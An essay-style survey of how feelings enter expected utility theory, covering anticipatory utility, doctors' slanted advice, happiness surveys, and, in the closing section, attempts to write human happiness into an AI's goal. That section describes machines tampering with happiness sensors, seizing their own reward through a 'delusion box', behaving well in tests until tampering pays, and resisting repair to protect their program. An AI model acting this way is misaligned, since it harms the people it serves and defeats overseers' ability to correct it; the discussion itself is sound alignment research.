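Eliaz and Spiegler also describe a patient whose preferences the theory can't explain. When she is nearly sure of being healthy, she wants the most accurate test available, and when she is nearly sure of being ill, she wants to know as little as possible. Consider a test that either clears her or raises the risk to 90%. A complete test differs only in that it settles the question when the risk reaches 90%. If she prefers the complete test while nearly sure of being healthy, she must therefore want the truth at 90%. The same argument works for any other level of risk. The theory does allow her to prefer a complete test to no test when the risk is low and the reverse when it is high, but then at low risk she would prefer the test that stops at 90% to the complete one.

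Eliaz and Spiegler leave open the possibility that feelings influence people's attitudes to information. The repair they favour is to drop the theory's assumption that people revise their beliefs correctly. This may well be more realistic, but that assumption made the theory's predictions definite.

### From beliefs to feelings

Choices are therefore a poor source of information about φ, the link between beliefs and feelings, but a theorist must know φ to use Caplin and Leahy's formula. Whether a person should take a free test depended on which curve was used, 10p² or 10√p, and none of the axioms gives a reason to choose one over the other.

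The link may not depend on probabilities alone. In his slides, Caplin models the psychologist Kim Witte's work on frightening health messages by treating fear as danger multiplied by attention. Suppose a precaution halves a risk from 10% to 5%, but taking it keeps the danger in mind. If it triples the person's attention, fear rises from 10 to 15. If it raises attention by only a fifth, fear falls to 6. A louder warning increases all attention in proportion, so it makes the precaution less attractive in the first case and more attractive in the second. *Information Greenhouse* (2024), a model of doctors and patients, also separates the effect of news on a patient's belief from its effect on the feeling attached to that belief.

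Caplin suggests estimating the link from what people buy, as in research on the demand for fear-related goods after attacks, and from what they report feeling and how their bodies react. He calls using such evidence challenging because researchers must decide which states matter, what produces them and how to measure them.

People also have feelings about their feelings. A patient may dread the illness and also the month they will spend dreading it. Suppose the first worry lowers utility by 1, worrying about that worry lowers it by half as much, and so on. The total loss is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. But if each worry is as bad as the one before, the total has no limit. Kőszegi avoids this problem by assuming that people care only about expectations of physical outcomes. This simplifies the model, but people who are afraid of panic attacks seem to dread the anxiety itself.

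In games, a person's feelings can depend on their beliefs about other people's beliefs. For example, they may feel guilty about what they think someone else expected of them. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games*, point out that the general theory involves infinite hierarchies of such beliefs. Mathematicians can handle these hierarchies, so they do not make the theory incoherent. But Battigalli and colleagues say the theory gives little guidance on how to model particular motives.

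### When illusions pay

If beliefs are pleasant or unpleasant in themselves, a person may be better off with false ones. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker built a theory on this idea in *Optimal Expectations* (2005), in which people hold the beliefs that best balance the pleasure of optimism against the harm from worse decisions. Suppose overestimating the chance of success by b adds 10b to a person's utility through pleasure and subtracts 100b² through worse decisions. The best overestimate is then 5 percentage points, which adds 0.5 and subtracts 0.25. Brunnermeier and Parker find that some optimism typically makes people better off, because a slight error in a belief barely affects the quality of their decisions.

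Like Kőszegi, Caplin and Leahy exclude this by assuming that people reason correctly from what they know. But the assumption does not limit what an adviser who knows more can do. In *Emotional Agency* (2006), Kőszegi considers an adviser, such as a doctor, who wants only to maximize the patient's total utility, which includes later health and present hope.

Suppose a third of cancer patients have a good prognosis, a third a borderline one and a third a terminal one. Their later health depends on the treatment:

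| Prognosis | Aggressive treatment | Palliative care |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 5 |
| Borderline | 3 | 4 |
| Terminal | −10 | 2 |

The doctor can't prove the prognosis to the patient but can recommend a treatment. Health and anticipation count equally, and anticipation is the level of health the patient expects after hearing the advice. If the doctor always recommends the healthiest treatment, patients advised to have aggressive treatment expect a health level of 10, and patients advised to have palliative treatment expect 3, the average of 4 and 2.

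Now consider a borderline patient. Palliative care would give 4 of health and 3 of hope, while aggressive treatment would give 3 of health and 10 of hope. The doctor who wants to maximize the patient's utility recommends aggressive treatment. But if the patients know how doctors think, "aggressive" no longer means a good prognosis. It means a good or a borderline one, and so an average health of 6.5. "Palliative" now means a terminal prognosis, and an expected health of 2. The doctor still does best to recommend aggressive treatment to borderline patients, for a total of 9.5 against 6. The averages over all patients are these:

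| Advice | Health | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| Always the healthiest treatment | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Slanted, and patients allow for it | 5 | 5 |
| Slanted, and patients trust it | 5 | 7.7 |

Slanted advice leaves patients worse off when they recognize the slant. Their health is worse, and so are their hopes, since on average they expect exactly the health they will get. Kőszegi finds that the more weight patients' feelings have, the worse the doctor's advice becomes. Both doctor and patients would gain if the doctor could commit in advance to recommending the healthiest treatment, and Kőszegi suggests that professional guidelines may partly serve this purpose. But when patients take the advice at face value, slanting it increases their total utility from 10.7 to 12.7, even though their health suffers.

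The result is different if the doctor can show patients their test results and would never lie about them. If patients in the earlier example with a 10% risk know that the doctor has their results, those who hear nothing will conclude that they are ill, so the doctor gains nothing by keeping quiet. But if the doctor has results for only half of the patients and reveals only the good ones, patients who hear nothing have about an 18% risk of being ill. Those who are ill are spared a certainty that would frighten them far more. Kőszegi finds that in such cases the doctor will share good news and hide bad news, unless the news is so bad that a patient who did not know it might make a very harmful mistake.

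How much such an adviser should tell a patient depends on how much weight the patient gives to hope, and the patient's own choices do not reveal this. In Kőszegi's model, patients who give very different weights to hope make the same choices for themselves, because each tries to get the best health given what they know. *The supply of information by a concerned expert* (Caplin and Leahy, 2004) likewise shows that no utility function derived in the standard way from people's choices can settle how much an expert should tell. Kőszegi suggests observing the choices of a representative who knows the person's preferences and acts for them, because a representative can make the person's beliefs differ from what will happen. But the representative would first have to learn those preferences in some other way.

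The theory also leaves out a reason for honesty, which is that many people would object to being misled about their illness, even if they never found out. A borderline patient who trusts the slanted advice feels the same hope, while it lasts, as a patient whose prognosis is good. If outcomes are only states of mind, this hope is worth the same to both. We could add "and the belief was true" to the description of the outcome, but the outcome would then no longer consist only of feelings, and someone would still have to ask patients how much hope they would give up for the truth.

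## What happiness surveys can and cannot supply (2006 to 2026)

Since choices reveal so little about feelings, researchers often ask people directly how they feel. Interviewers for the US General Social Survey ask whether people are "very happy, pretty happy, or not too happy". The European Social Survey uses scales from 0 to 10, one for happiness and one for satisfaction with life as a whole. If an answer of 7 were a utility of 7, expected utility theory would be easy to apply to happiness. Someone thinking of moving to a new city could find out how people who had moved there rated their lives, multiply each rating by the share of people who gave it, and add up the results.

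In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that happiness did not rise over time as incomes grew. Either decades of growth did people little good, or happiness ratings measure something other than utility.

### Happiness as a reaction to news

Kimball and Willis (2023), in *Utility and Happiness*, develop an idea that they had put forward by 2006. They divide a person's happiness at any time into two parts. Baseline mood is the lasting part, and depends on such things as genes, sleep, exercise, time with friends and social rank. Elation is a short-lived reaction to news about how well life is going to go. (Bad news produces the opposite, dismay.)

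Let vₜ be a person's lifetime utility at time t, meaning the value of everything they care about from then on, weighted as their choices would weight it. The news is the difference between this value and what the person expected it to be:

newsₜ = vₜ − Eₜ₋₁(vₜ)

happinessₜ = baseline moodₜ + elation(newsₜ, newsₜ₋₁, …).

Suppose a woman has an even chance of getting a job. Her lifetime utility will be 120 with the job and 100 without it, so while she waits she expects 110. An offer is then good news worth 10, and a rejection is bad news worth 10. Suppose also that her baseline mood is 6 out of 10 and the job doesn't affect it, and that 10 units of good news add 1 point to her happiness in the first month, half a point in the second, and so on. If she gets the job, the figures are these:

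| | While waiting | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime utility | 110 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Happiness | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 | about 6 |

A researcher who interviews her after a year will find her no happier than before, although she still much prefers having the job. If she had been certain of getting it, the offer would not have made her happier even on the day it came.

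Kimball and Willis cite a British study in which a windfall of £10,000, usually from a lottery, raised happiness in its first year six times as much as an extra £10,000 of annual income. The income is worth far more, but people who have had it for some time are used to it. Kimball and Willis also cite evidence that people whose husband or wife dies after a warning suffer a smaller and shorter drop in happiness after the death. This fits the model, because they have already reacted to some of the bad news.

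Happiness could guide some decisions even if it consisted only of reactions to change. Suppose people value next year 10% less than this year, and happiness each year is the rise or fall in their standard of living. A permanent gain of 1 in living standards is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, and a gain that lasts one year is worth 1. The permanent gain produces happiness of 1 in the first year and none after that. The temporary gain produces 1 in the first year and −1 in the second, which is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 in total. The permanent gain is therefore ten times as valuable whether we add up living standards or happiness. But people who have always lived at a standard of 8 would report the same happiness as people who have always lived at 5, so we could not tell from their answers which society it is better to be born into.

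Kimball and Willis think utility has risen while happiness has not. They argue that few people who remembered the past accurately would want to return to the conditions of fifty years ago. They also point to the millions of migrants who leave close communities for richer countries, with no sign of widespread regret. This evidence is suggestive, but migrants are not typical of the people they leave behind, and nobody can choose which era to live in.

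It is still puzzling that richer people don't use their money to improve their baseline mood. Kimball and Willis suggest that exercise and friendship take time, which may have become more expensive relative to other goods. People may also not know what would improve their mood, just as they may not know what would improve their health.

The model is rather flexible, since any effect that lasts counts as baseline mood and any effect that fades can count as elation. To test it, researchers would have to record what people expected as well as what happened to them. But it offers another explanation for choices that look like mistakes. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that Germans with longer commutes were less satisfied with their lives, and concluded that commuters misjudge what will make them happy. Kimball and Willis reply that commuters may knowingly give up some happiness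 for a better school for their children. They would call the commute a mistake only if commuters regretted it, or wanted to change their decision after seeing the evidence.

### Choosing the less happy option

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, including Kimball, tested whether people knowingly make such choices. They asked 2,699 people about imaginary decisions: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a national telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. One decision was between a job that pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and one that pays $140,000 and allows six. Most participants said which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. Because the same person predicted both, wrong forecasts of happiness could not explain a difference between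 the two answers.

The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, but agreement varied greatly with the decision. These are some of the results for students, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way:

| Decision | Answers agree | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Visiting family or saving money | 83% | 12% | 5% |
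| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Selective college or sociable college | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

In all seven decisions that involved money, people were more likely to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier. In the telephone survey, only 8% of people gave conflicting answers about sleep and income, but nearly all of that 8% would have chosen the income, even though they expected the sleep to make them happier. Random mistakes would not usually produce such one-sided disagreements.

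When the researchers asked the students about any such disagreements, only 7% called them mistakes, and 23% thought they would regret them. Asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the contrast. In comparable surveys that asked each person only one of the questions, the average gap between the two sets of answers was 7.4 percentage points instead of 10.8.

The students also predicted how each option would affect eleven other things. The happiness they expected for themselves was by far the best predictor of their choices, and accounted for 38% of the variation in how strongly they favoured an option. Adding the other eleven raised this to only 41%. The most important of these were a sense of purpose, control over life, the family's happiness and social status. But in the decision between a passion and a practical career, happiness alone accounted for 24%, and the other factors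 raised this to 37%. Happiness was therefore the weakest stand-in for utility in a decision of the kind that students considered important.

Some students also chose between being born in 1950 and in 1990. Most preferred 1990 and expected to be happier then. A smaller number chose 1990 despite expecting to be happier in 1950, and they outnumbered those who did the reverse. This supports Kimball and Willis's view that people can prefer a later era without expecting it to make them happier.

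Imaginary choices have no consequences, so Benjamin and the same three colleagues next studied a real one. For *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), they surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students had spent months on the decision, and the national system that matches them to hospitals gives them almost no reason to misstate their preferences.

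One question asked students to place their life at each hospital on a ladder that runs from the worst possible life to the best. When a student's answers differed between two hospitals, the hospital with the higher answer was the one the student had ranked higher in 80% of cases, compared with 77% for life satisfaction and 71% for happiness. Yet all three measures gave less weight to prestige and to the wishes of the student's partner than the students' choices did, and more to social life. Combining the three measures, or adding predictions of happiness for the rest of the student's life, did not remove these differences.

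A measure can have the wrong weights and still usually pick the preferred option. Suppose a student gives prestige and social life equal weight when choosing a hospital, but social life adds three times as much as prestige to their expected happiness. A hospital that is one point better than another on both ranks higher by either measure. A hospital that is two points worse on prestige and one point better on social life ranks lower by the student's choice weights (−2 + 1 = −1) but higher by expected happiness (−2 + 3 = 1). Ratings are therefore least reliable as a guide to choice when people must trade one good thing for another.

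The life satisfaction question matched choices best, but Kimball and Willis cite research showing that people make up judgments of their whole life on the spot. In one experiment, the correlation between students' life satisfaction and how often they went on dates rose from 0.1 to 0.7 when the question about dating came first. Kimball and Willis prefer questions about current feelings, which are easier to answer but leave out more of what people want from their lives.

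### The distance between the answers

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, raise a problem that would remain even if people wanted nothing except happiness. Suppose half of group A answer 1 on a scale from 1 to 3, and the other half answer 3, while everyone in group B answers 2. Both groups average 2. But the numbers record only an order, and other numbers in the same order give different results:

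| Scores for the three answers | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1, 2.5, 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Group A has the same form as an even chance of 1 or 3, and group B has the same form as a sure 2. The same difficulty arose when "happiness 5" and "happiness 9" had to be compared with a sure 7, and asking more people doesn't solve it.

People who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are. Without assumptions about how happiness varies within each answer, we can be certain that group A is happier on average than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and at least as many people in A give the highest answer as in B give the middle one. Real groups hardly ever meet these conditions.

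Researchers usually assume instead that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Suppose the first group has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 1.0, while the second has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1.4. Replacing each person's happiness h with eʰ keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The average of eʰ is e raised to the mean plus half the variance, which is e^1.5, or 4.48, for the first group and e^1.6, or 4.95, for the second. The second group now has the higher average. Stretching the top or bottom of the scale enough can reverse any comparison between two groups' averages unless their variances are exactly equal.

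In a 2018 empirical appendix, Bond and Lang applied this to nine well-known findings, including those about income, age, marriage and disability. None met the strict conditions, and stretching the happiness scale in a suitable way could reverse each of them. In the American data, both average happiness and its spread fall slightly as national income rises. If we stretch the bottom of the scale, so that differences among unhappy people count for more, the narrower spread raises the average enough that happiness rises with income. A moderate stretch reverses the relationship, but the reversed relationship is statistically significant only if the stretch is about three times as strong.

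These results show what the survey answers leave open, but they don't identify the correct stretch. Bond and Lang point out that wealth and income have very lopsided distributions, and see no reason to rule out the same for happiness. This is a fair point about proof, but a finding is better supported if only an extreme stretch can reverse it than if a slight one can.

Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups use the scale in the same way. With three possible answers, nobody can tell whether men are happier than women or just have lower standards for calling themselves happy. With four or more, researchers can estimate where each group draws the lines between answers, provided that happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one. They rejected the hypothesis of equal standards every time they tested it. But this result could mean that the assumed shape of the happiness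 distribution is wrong, rather than that the groups have different standards.

### What later behaviour shows

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, agree that these scales have no objective basis, but show that the answers predict what people do. Using data on about 700,000 people from three countries over four decades, they compared people's ratings with later actions such as moving home, leaving a partner, changing jobs and going to hospital. A single rating predicted these actions better than a set of economic and social facts about the person. According to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*, people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had about a 10% chance of quitting, and those who gave lower ratings were more likely to quit.

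This is good evidence that the answers are not arbitrary. Kaiser and Oswald also found that the relationship between ratings and actions was close to a straight line, so each step down the scale raised the chance of leaving by a similar amount. This does not show that the steps are equal in feeling. The step from 1 to 2 could be a much bigger improvement in feeling than the step from 6 to 7, while very unhappy people respond less to each unit of improvement. The two differences would then cancel out and produce the same straight line.

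They would have to cancel out for homes, partners, jobs and health, which seems unlikely unless they have a common cause. One possible cause is that people who already intend to leave a job rate it low for that reason. The rating would then partly measure decision utility. This is less plausible for hospital visits, since people don't usually plan those out of dissatisfaction.

The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, a reply to doubts such as Bond and Lang's, examines how people report their feelings. We can treat ratings as amounts of happiness only if equal steps in the answers reflect equal steps in feeling, and the same number means the same thing for different people and at different times. A defender can argue that people want interviewers to understand them, and that ten equal steps are the most obvious way to read a scale from 0 to 10. This makes equal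 steps a reasonable first guess for a numbered scale, but it helps less with verbal answers such as "pretty happy", and it doesn't guarantee that two people have the same idea of a 10.

Loewenstein and Ubel's comparison of patients with healthy people supports the view that ratings are comparable. But the effect of the question about dating shows that the same person's standards can shift within minutes, and the 2025 gambles over life satisfaction did not settle whether the steps on the scale are equal.

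### Ratings in public policy

Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, argues that governments must first decide what they want a happiness rating to measure. A rating could be evidence of the quality of people's experience, or of how far they have got what they want, which Adler calls preference utility.

Ratings are also hard to interpret as evidence of preferences. If one person answers 6 and another 8, the second may have more of what they both want, the two may want different things, or the second may use higher numbers. Adler thinks it is much better to describe specific options and ask people which they prefer. Each person then compares the options by their own standards, and nobody has to interpret a number.

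Ratings are more natural as evidence of experience, but they can measure all of a person's well-being only if well-being consists entirely of good experiences, a view Adler calls highly controversial. He finds it more plausible that experience is one part of well-being, but then someone has to decide how much weight to give it relative to the other parts.

Economists have nevertheless found a use for ratings that assumes less about the scale. Suppose an extra $1,000 a year raises life satisfaction by 0.01 points, and living away from airport noise raises it by 0.05. Quiet is then worth $5,000 a year, and a government can include this sum in a cost-benefit analysis. As Adler notes, the method needs only the order of the answers. Stretching the scale changes both effects by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, just as squaring all the utilities left the relative value of bread and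 tea unchanged.

But this brings back Robbins's problem of rich and poor. Suppose quiet adds 0.05 points for everyone, while $1,000 adds 0.01 for a rich family and 0.05 for a poor one. Quiet is then worth $5,000 to the rich family and only $1,000 to the poor one, so a government that counts in dollars will build noise barriers in rich districts first. Counting in points of satisfaction would treat both families equally, but it requires that the steps on the scale be equal and that everyone use the same standard, and Bond and Lang question both. The dollar values may also overstate what people would pay, because in Benjamin and colleagues' study money counted for more in people's choices than in their predictions of happiness.

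Some governments want an index of national happiness to set beside national income, and Bhutan has long used the idea of "Gross National Happiness". Angner (2009), in *The Politics of Happiness*, points out that the two measures share two faults. Both ignore how evenly people share the benefits, and both count rights and freedoms only through their effects on the total. Publishing the full distribution of survey answers would help with the first fault but not the second.

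There is a case for collecting happiness ratings even if they are never added up. People don't buy clean air by the day, so prices and choices provide little information about its value. People also often choose badly because they mispredict their feelings. Kimball and Willis compare baseline mood to health, which is also only one of the things people want. Research into what improves baseline mood would help people even if no government tried to maximize it.

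### Using ratings in a decision

A person deciding whether to move can use other people's answers without treating them as utilities. Suppose comparable people who stayed and people who moved gave these answers some time after the first excitement had passed:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Moved to city X | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Moved to city Y | 30% | 20% | 50% |

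City X beats staying under any scoring that gives happier answers higher scores, because fewer people there are at the bottom of the scale and more are at the top. This doesn't meet Bond and Lang's strict conditions, since the few unhappy people in city X might be far more miserable than the unhappy people who stayed. But without a reason to suspect this, preferring city X is sensible.

City Y has a larger share of people who are very happy and a larger share who are not too happy, so the choice depends on how the three answers are spaced. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, moving there averages 1.2 and staying averages 1.1. The person's own choices between gambles can determine the spacing, as with tea, coffee and milk. Suppose being pretty happy for certain is as good to them as a 75% chance of being very happy and a 25% chance of being not too happy. If not too happy has utility 0 and very happy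 has utility 1, pretty happy has utility 0.75. Staying is then worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.675, and moving to city Y is worth 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.65, so this person should stay.

The survey answers here supply the outcomes and their probabilities, and the person's own preferences supply the utilities. The person doesn't need to know whether each answer differs from the next by the same amount of happiness, but does need to understand what other people mean by "pretty happy" and expect to react to the move much as those people did. If the person also cares about purpose or family, the outcomes must also include these.

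Deciding for someone else is harder than deciding for oneself. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes a woman, Norma, who splits a sum of money equally because she would feel responsible for any other division. She would prefer that someone else give her all of it. A planner who copied her choice would split the money too, and so give her less than she wants. The paper proposes describing each option by the mental states it produces, measuring those states with survey answers, and using choices to find out which combinations people prefer. The planner could then give Norma all the money without making her feel responsible. But the planner would have to know what her ratings mean, which she never needed to explain when choosing for herself.

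## Writing human happiness into a machine's goal (2001 to 2020)

A planner who wants Norma to be happy has to judge her feelings from what she says and does. A machine acting for people would have to do the same, and a powerful one could also change the evidence it relied on. Researchers were arguing about this danger before such machines existed.

### Smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) wanted machines far more intelligent than people to value human happiness. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because they are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. He preferred reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries different actions and learns to favour those that bring a numerical reward. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers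 would then build this ability into more intelligent machines and use it to set their reward. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and these predictions would count towards the reward.

Hibbard saw that a goal of raising people's average happiness could favor the death of unhappy people. Suppose nine people have a happiness of 7 and one has a happiness of 2. The average is 6.5, and it rises to 7 if the unhappy person dies. In an email to the SL4 discussion list, Hibbard (2006) proposed scoring dead people at the lowest possible level. If that level is 0, the death lowers the average to 6.3. He also gave unhappiness more weight than happiness, much as prioritarians do.

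Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the risks of AI at the Singularity Institute, objected in 2003 that a euphoria drug or vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy the recognizer. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine's model of the world would connect happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with drug addiction. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

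In a later book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might cover the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiling faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions contradictory because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy and too stupid to tell a picture from a face.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered that a machine could tell two things apart and still not classify them as its programmers would wish. If the programmers label photographs of smiling people as positive examples, and photographs of frowns, cats and boats as negative ones, then "smiling person" fits all the labels, but so does "anything shaped like a smile". A machine that learned the second concept could distinguish a molecular picture of a smile from a person and still count the picture as a success.

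Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008) shows how little labelled examples narrow down the concept a machine might learn. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept can include or exclude each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so even a billion examples leave an enormous number. The machine must choose among these using a built-in preference, which may not match what people had in mind. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a possibly untrue story about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The program had learned to detect clouds, because all the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days.

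Hibbard thought a machine could learn people's classifications if it was rewarded for agreeing with them, and he had already revised his design along these lines. One learning process, rewarded in this way, would work out what counts as happiness, and another would learn how to bring it about (Hibbard, 2006). People could then correct the machine when unfamiliar cases came up. But a person's "yes" is also a signal, and Yudkowsky replied that the machine might mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes.

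Hibbard's optimism that machines could learn the concept has held up better. Present AI systems can easily distinguish a drawing of a smile from a happy person and explain why people care about the difference, though they learned this from huge amounts of human writing and images. Yudkowsky's essay also contains an objection that does not depend on any confusion about smiles. A machine that knew exactly which expressions people call smiles could still fix everyone's face in a permanent one, and smiles stop being good evidence of happiness once they are manufactured.

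### Rewarding the reading

The same difficulty affects any goal defined on a sensor. Suppose a machine's utility is the number on an instrument that measures people's happiness from 0 to 10. The machine can leave people at 6, with a reading of 6, or tamper with the instrument in a way that leaves them at 2, with a reading of 10. It will tamper, because 10 is more than 6. The calculation is correct and violates no axiom, but the designer has described outcomes by the instrument's reading instead of by people's happiness.

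A weaker machine with the same goal might behave well. Suppose an attempt to tamper succeeds with probability q, and if it fails, people repair the instrument, which then shows their true level of 2. The expected reading after an attempt is

10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q,

which exceeds 6 only if q is above one half. With a 40% chance of success, the expected reading is 5.2 and the machine leaves people alone. With a 60% chance, it is 6.8 and the machine tampers. Tests of the weaker machine would therefore have given no warning. A contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) repeats this point about smiles: in its early days the machine makes people smile in ordinary ways, and its designers take this as confirmation of their method.

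Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the problem with idealized agents based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that learns and plans with unlimited computing power. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The agent can program this box to replace its own observations.

The reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward permanently to 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability it assigns to such a box existing, and r the average reward it can expect without using one. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent always earns the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent must therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.6, this threshold is about 71%, though the agent may use the box at a lower P.

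Two other agents also use the box. One has a goal but judges success by its observations, so it uses the box to give itself the observations that success would produce. The other earns utility by predicting its observations correctly, so it uses the box to make them predictable. Both stop receiving information about the real world, while the reinforcement-learning agent can replace its reward and keep the rest of its information. The fourth agent earns utility by learning about the world. It has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn about the world from observations it has made up. It behaves as its designers intended, but its utility function gives human happiness no more weight than anything else it could learn about.

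In a second set of cases, the world can alter the agent's program. Ring and Orseau argue that, under some simplifying assumptions, the best reinforcement-learning agent then acts exactly like one that only has to survive. Its reward stays at 1 as long as its program remains intact, so the program is all it has to protect. A machine whose happiness reading was stuck at 10 would likewise have a reason to stop people from repairing it.

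Ring and Orseau gave arguments, and proofs where they could, about agents that no computer could run. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) nevertheless treats it as established that AIXI would eventually seize control of its own reward, and proposes a different design partly for that reason.

### Scoring the state of the world

Hibbard's response was to change what the utility function applies to. In 2012 he published a theory of model-based utility functions, in which an agent uses its observations to build a model of the world and then scores the states that the model describes. If h is the agent's history of actions and observations, an action a has the value

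P(s₁ | h, a) U(s₁) + P(s₂ | h, a) U(s₂) + …,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are possible states of the world. The instrument still matters as evidence, since a reading of 6 suggests that people are at 6. But the agent's model predicts that tampering would leave people at 2, so tampering scores 2 whatever the instrument shows, and leaving people alone scores 6.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares this with his own reason for not taking methamphetamine. He can predict that as an addict he would no longer value his health or his wife, and he judges that future by what he values now. "Wireheading" refers to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains. The *model-based* agents Hibbard describes have no reward signal to trigger.

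The method requires an accurate model, as Hibbard admits. He argues that an agent with a bad model will have simpler accidents first, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. But mistakes about happiness are harder to notice. A machine might predict every face, voice and survey answer correctly and still contain nothing that corresponds to how people feel. Suppose its learned model contains one quantity for how people feel and another for how they say they feel, and the two have almost always agreed. If a designer attaches the utility function to the second, the machine's goal again depends on an outward sign of happiness, as it did when the goal was defined by a sensor.

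Even if the designer chose the right quantity, it would have no fixed scale, which was Bond and Lang's objection to survey answers. The designer would also have to specify how much risk the machine should take with people's happiness.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) followed Hibbard in preferring a utility function defined over states of affairs to one defined over rewards. It mainly argued that human values are complex and would be difficult to specify in such a function. Hibbard's method removes a strong reason for the machine to deceive itself, but someone still has to identify what represents happiness in a model that people did not write.

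### When the model changes

Even if designers find the right quantity, the machine may later replace the model that contains it. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes a machine that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts a quantum model that may contain no clearly defined atoms, and its utility function no longer applies to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a model's account of what exists. A goal defined on the machine's inputs would survive the change, but he rejects such goals because inputs are only a proxy for what people want the machine to achieve.

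He proposes translating the new model into the old one. For each state in the new model, the machine calculates how likely it is to correspond to each state in the old one. It chooses these probabilities so that each model can reproduce, as closely as possible, the other's predictions about actions and observations. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it might correspond to.

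De Blanc tested this on a machine whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The machine's first model of the corridor has four places, but it then discovers that there are five. The best translation from ten attempts matches the new right-hand end with the old one, so the machine still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The translation matches the new middle place with each of the two old middle places with a probability of about one half.

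If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the result would be less obvious. The second place would still have a utility of 1, but the new middle place would have a utility of about 0.5, even though nothing in the designer's original wish implies that standing there is half a success.

A machine might similarly begin with a single level of happiness for each person and later learn to distinguish how people feel at each moment, how they remember feeling and how satisfied they are with their lives. As the cold-water experiment showed, a plan can improve how people remember an experience while adding to their pain. De Blanc's method would weight these quantities by how well they reproduce the old model's predictions. That is a reasonable way to translate one description into another, but people may care about the quantities in quite different proportions.

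De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. He noted that people's models of the world also change, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when this happens.

### Quantities that nobody observes

A machine might try to avoid the search for happiness by asking people which future they prefer. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes a hypothetical machine that shows a person pictures of possible worlds to rank. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures do not show it. The person therefore ranks this world about equal to one without a genocide, although they would much prefer the second if they knew.

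Wentworth concludes that human values depend on latent variables, which people infer through their own models of the world and never observe directly. Other people's happiness is one of them. A father who wants his daughter to be happy judges her mood from her face and voice, but he would not be satisfied with a convincing actor. Expected utility theory allows him to have this preference even if he is never certain how she feels.

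The preference is hard to pass on to a machine. The father's idea of happiness is part of his model, and the machine's model may contain nothing that matches it. He also has not estimated the happiness of most of the people he cares about, such as strangers he wishes well, so a machine could not find those estimates by studying his brain or choices.

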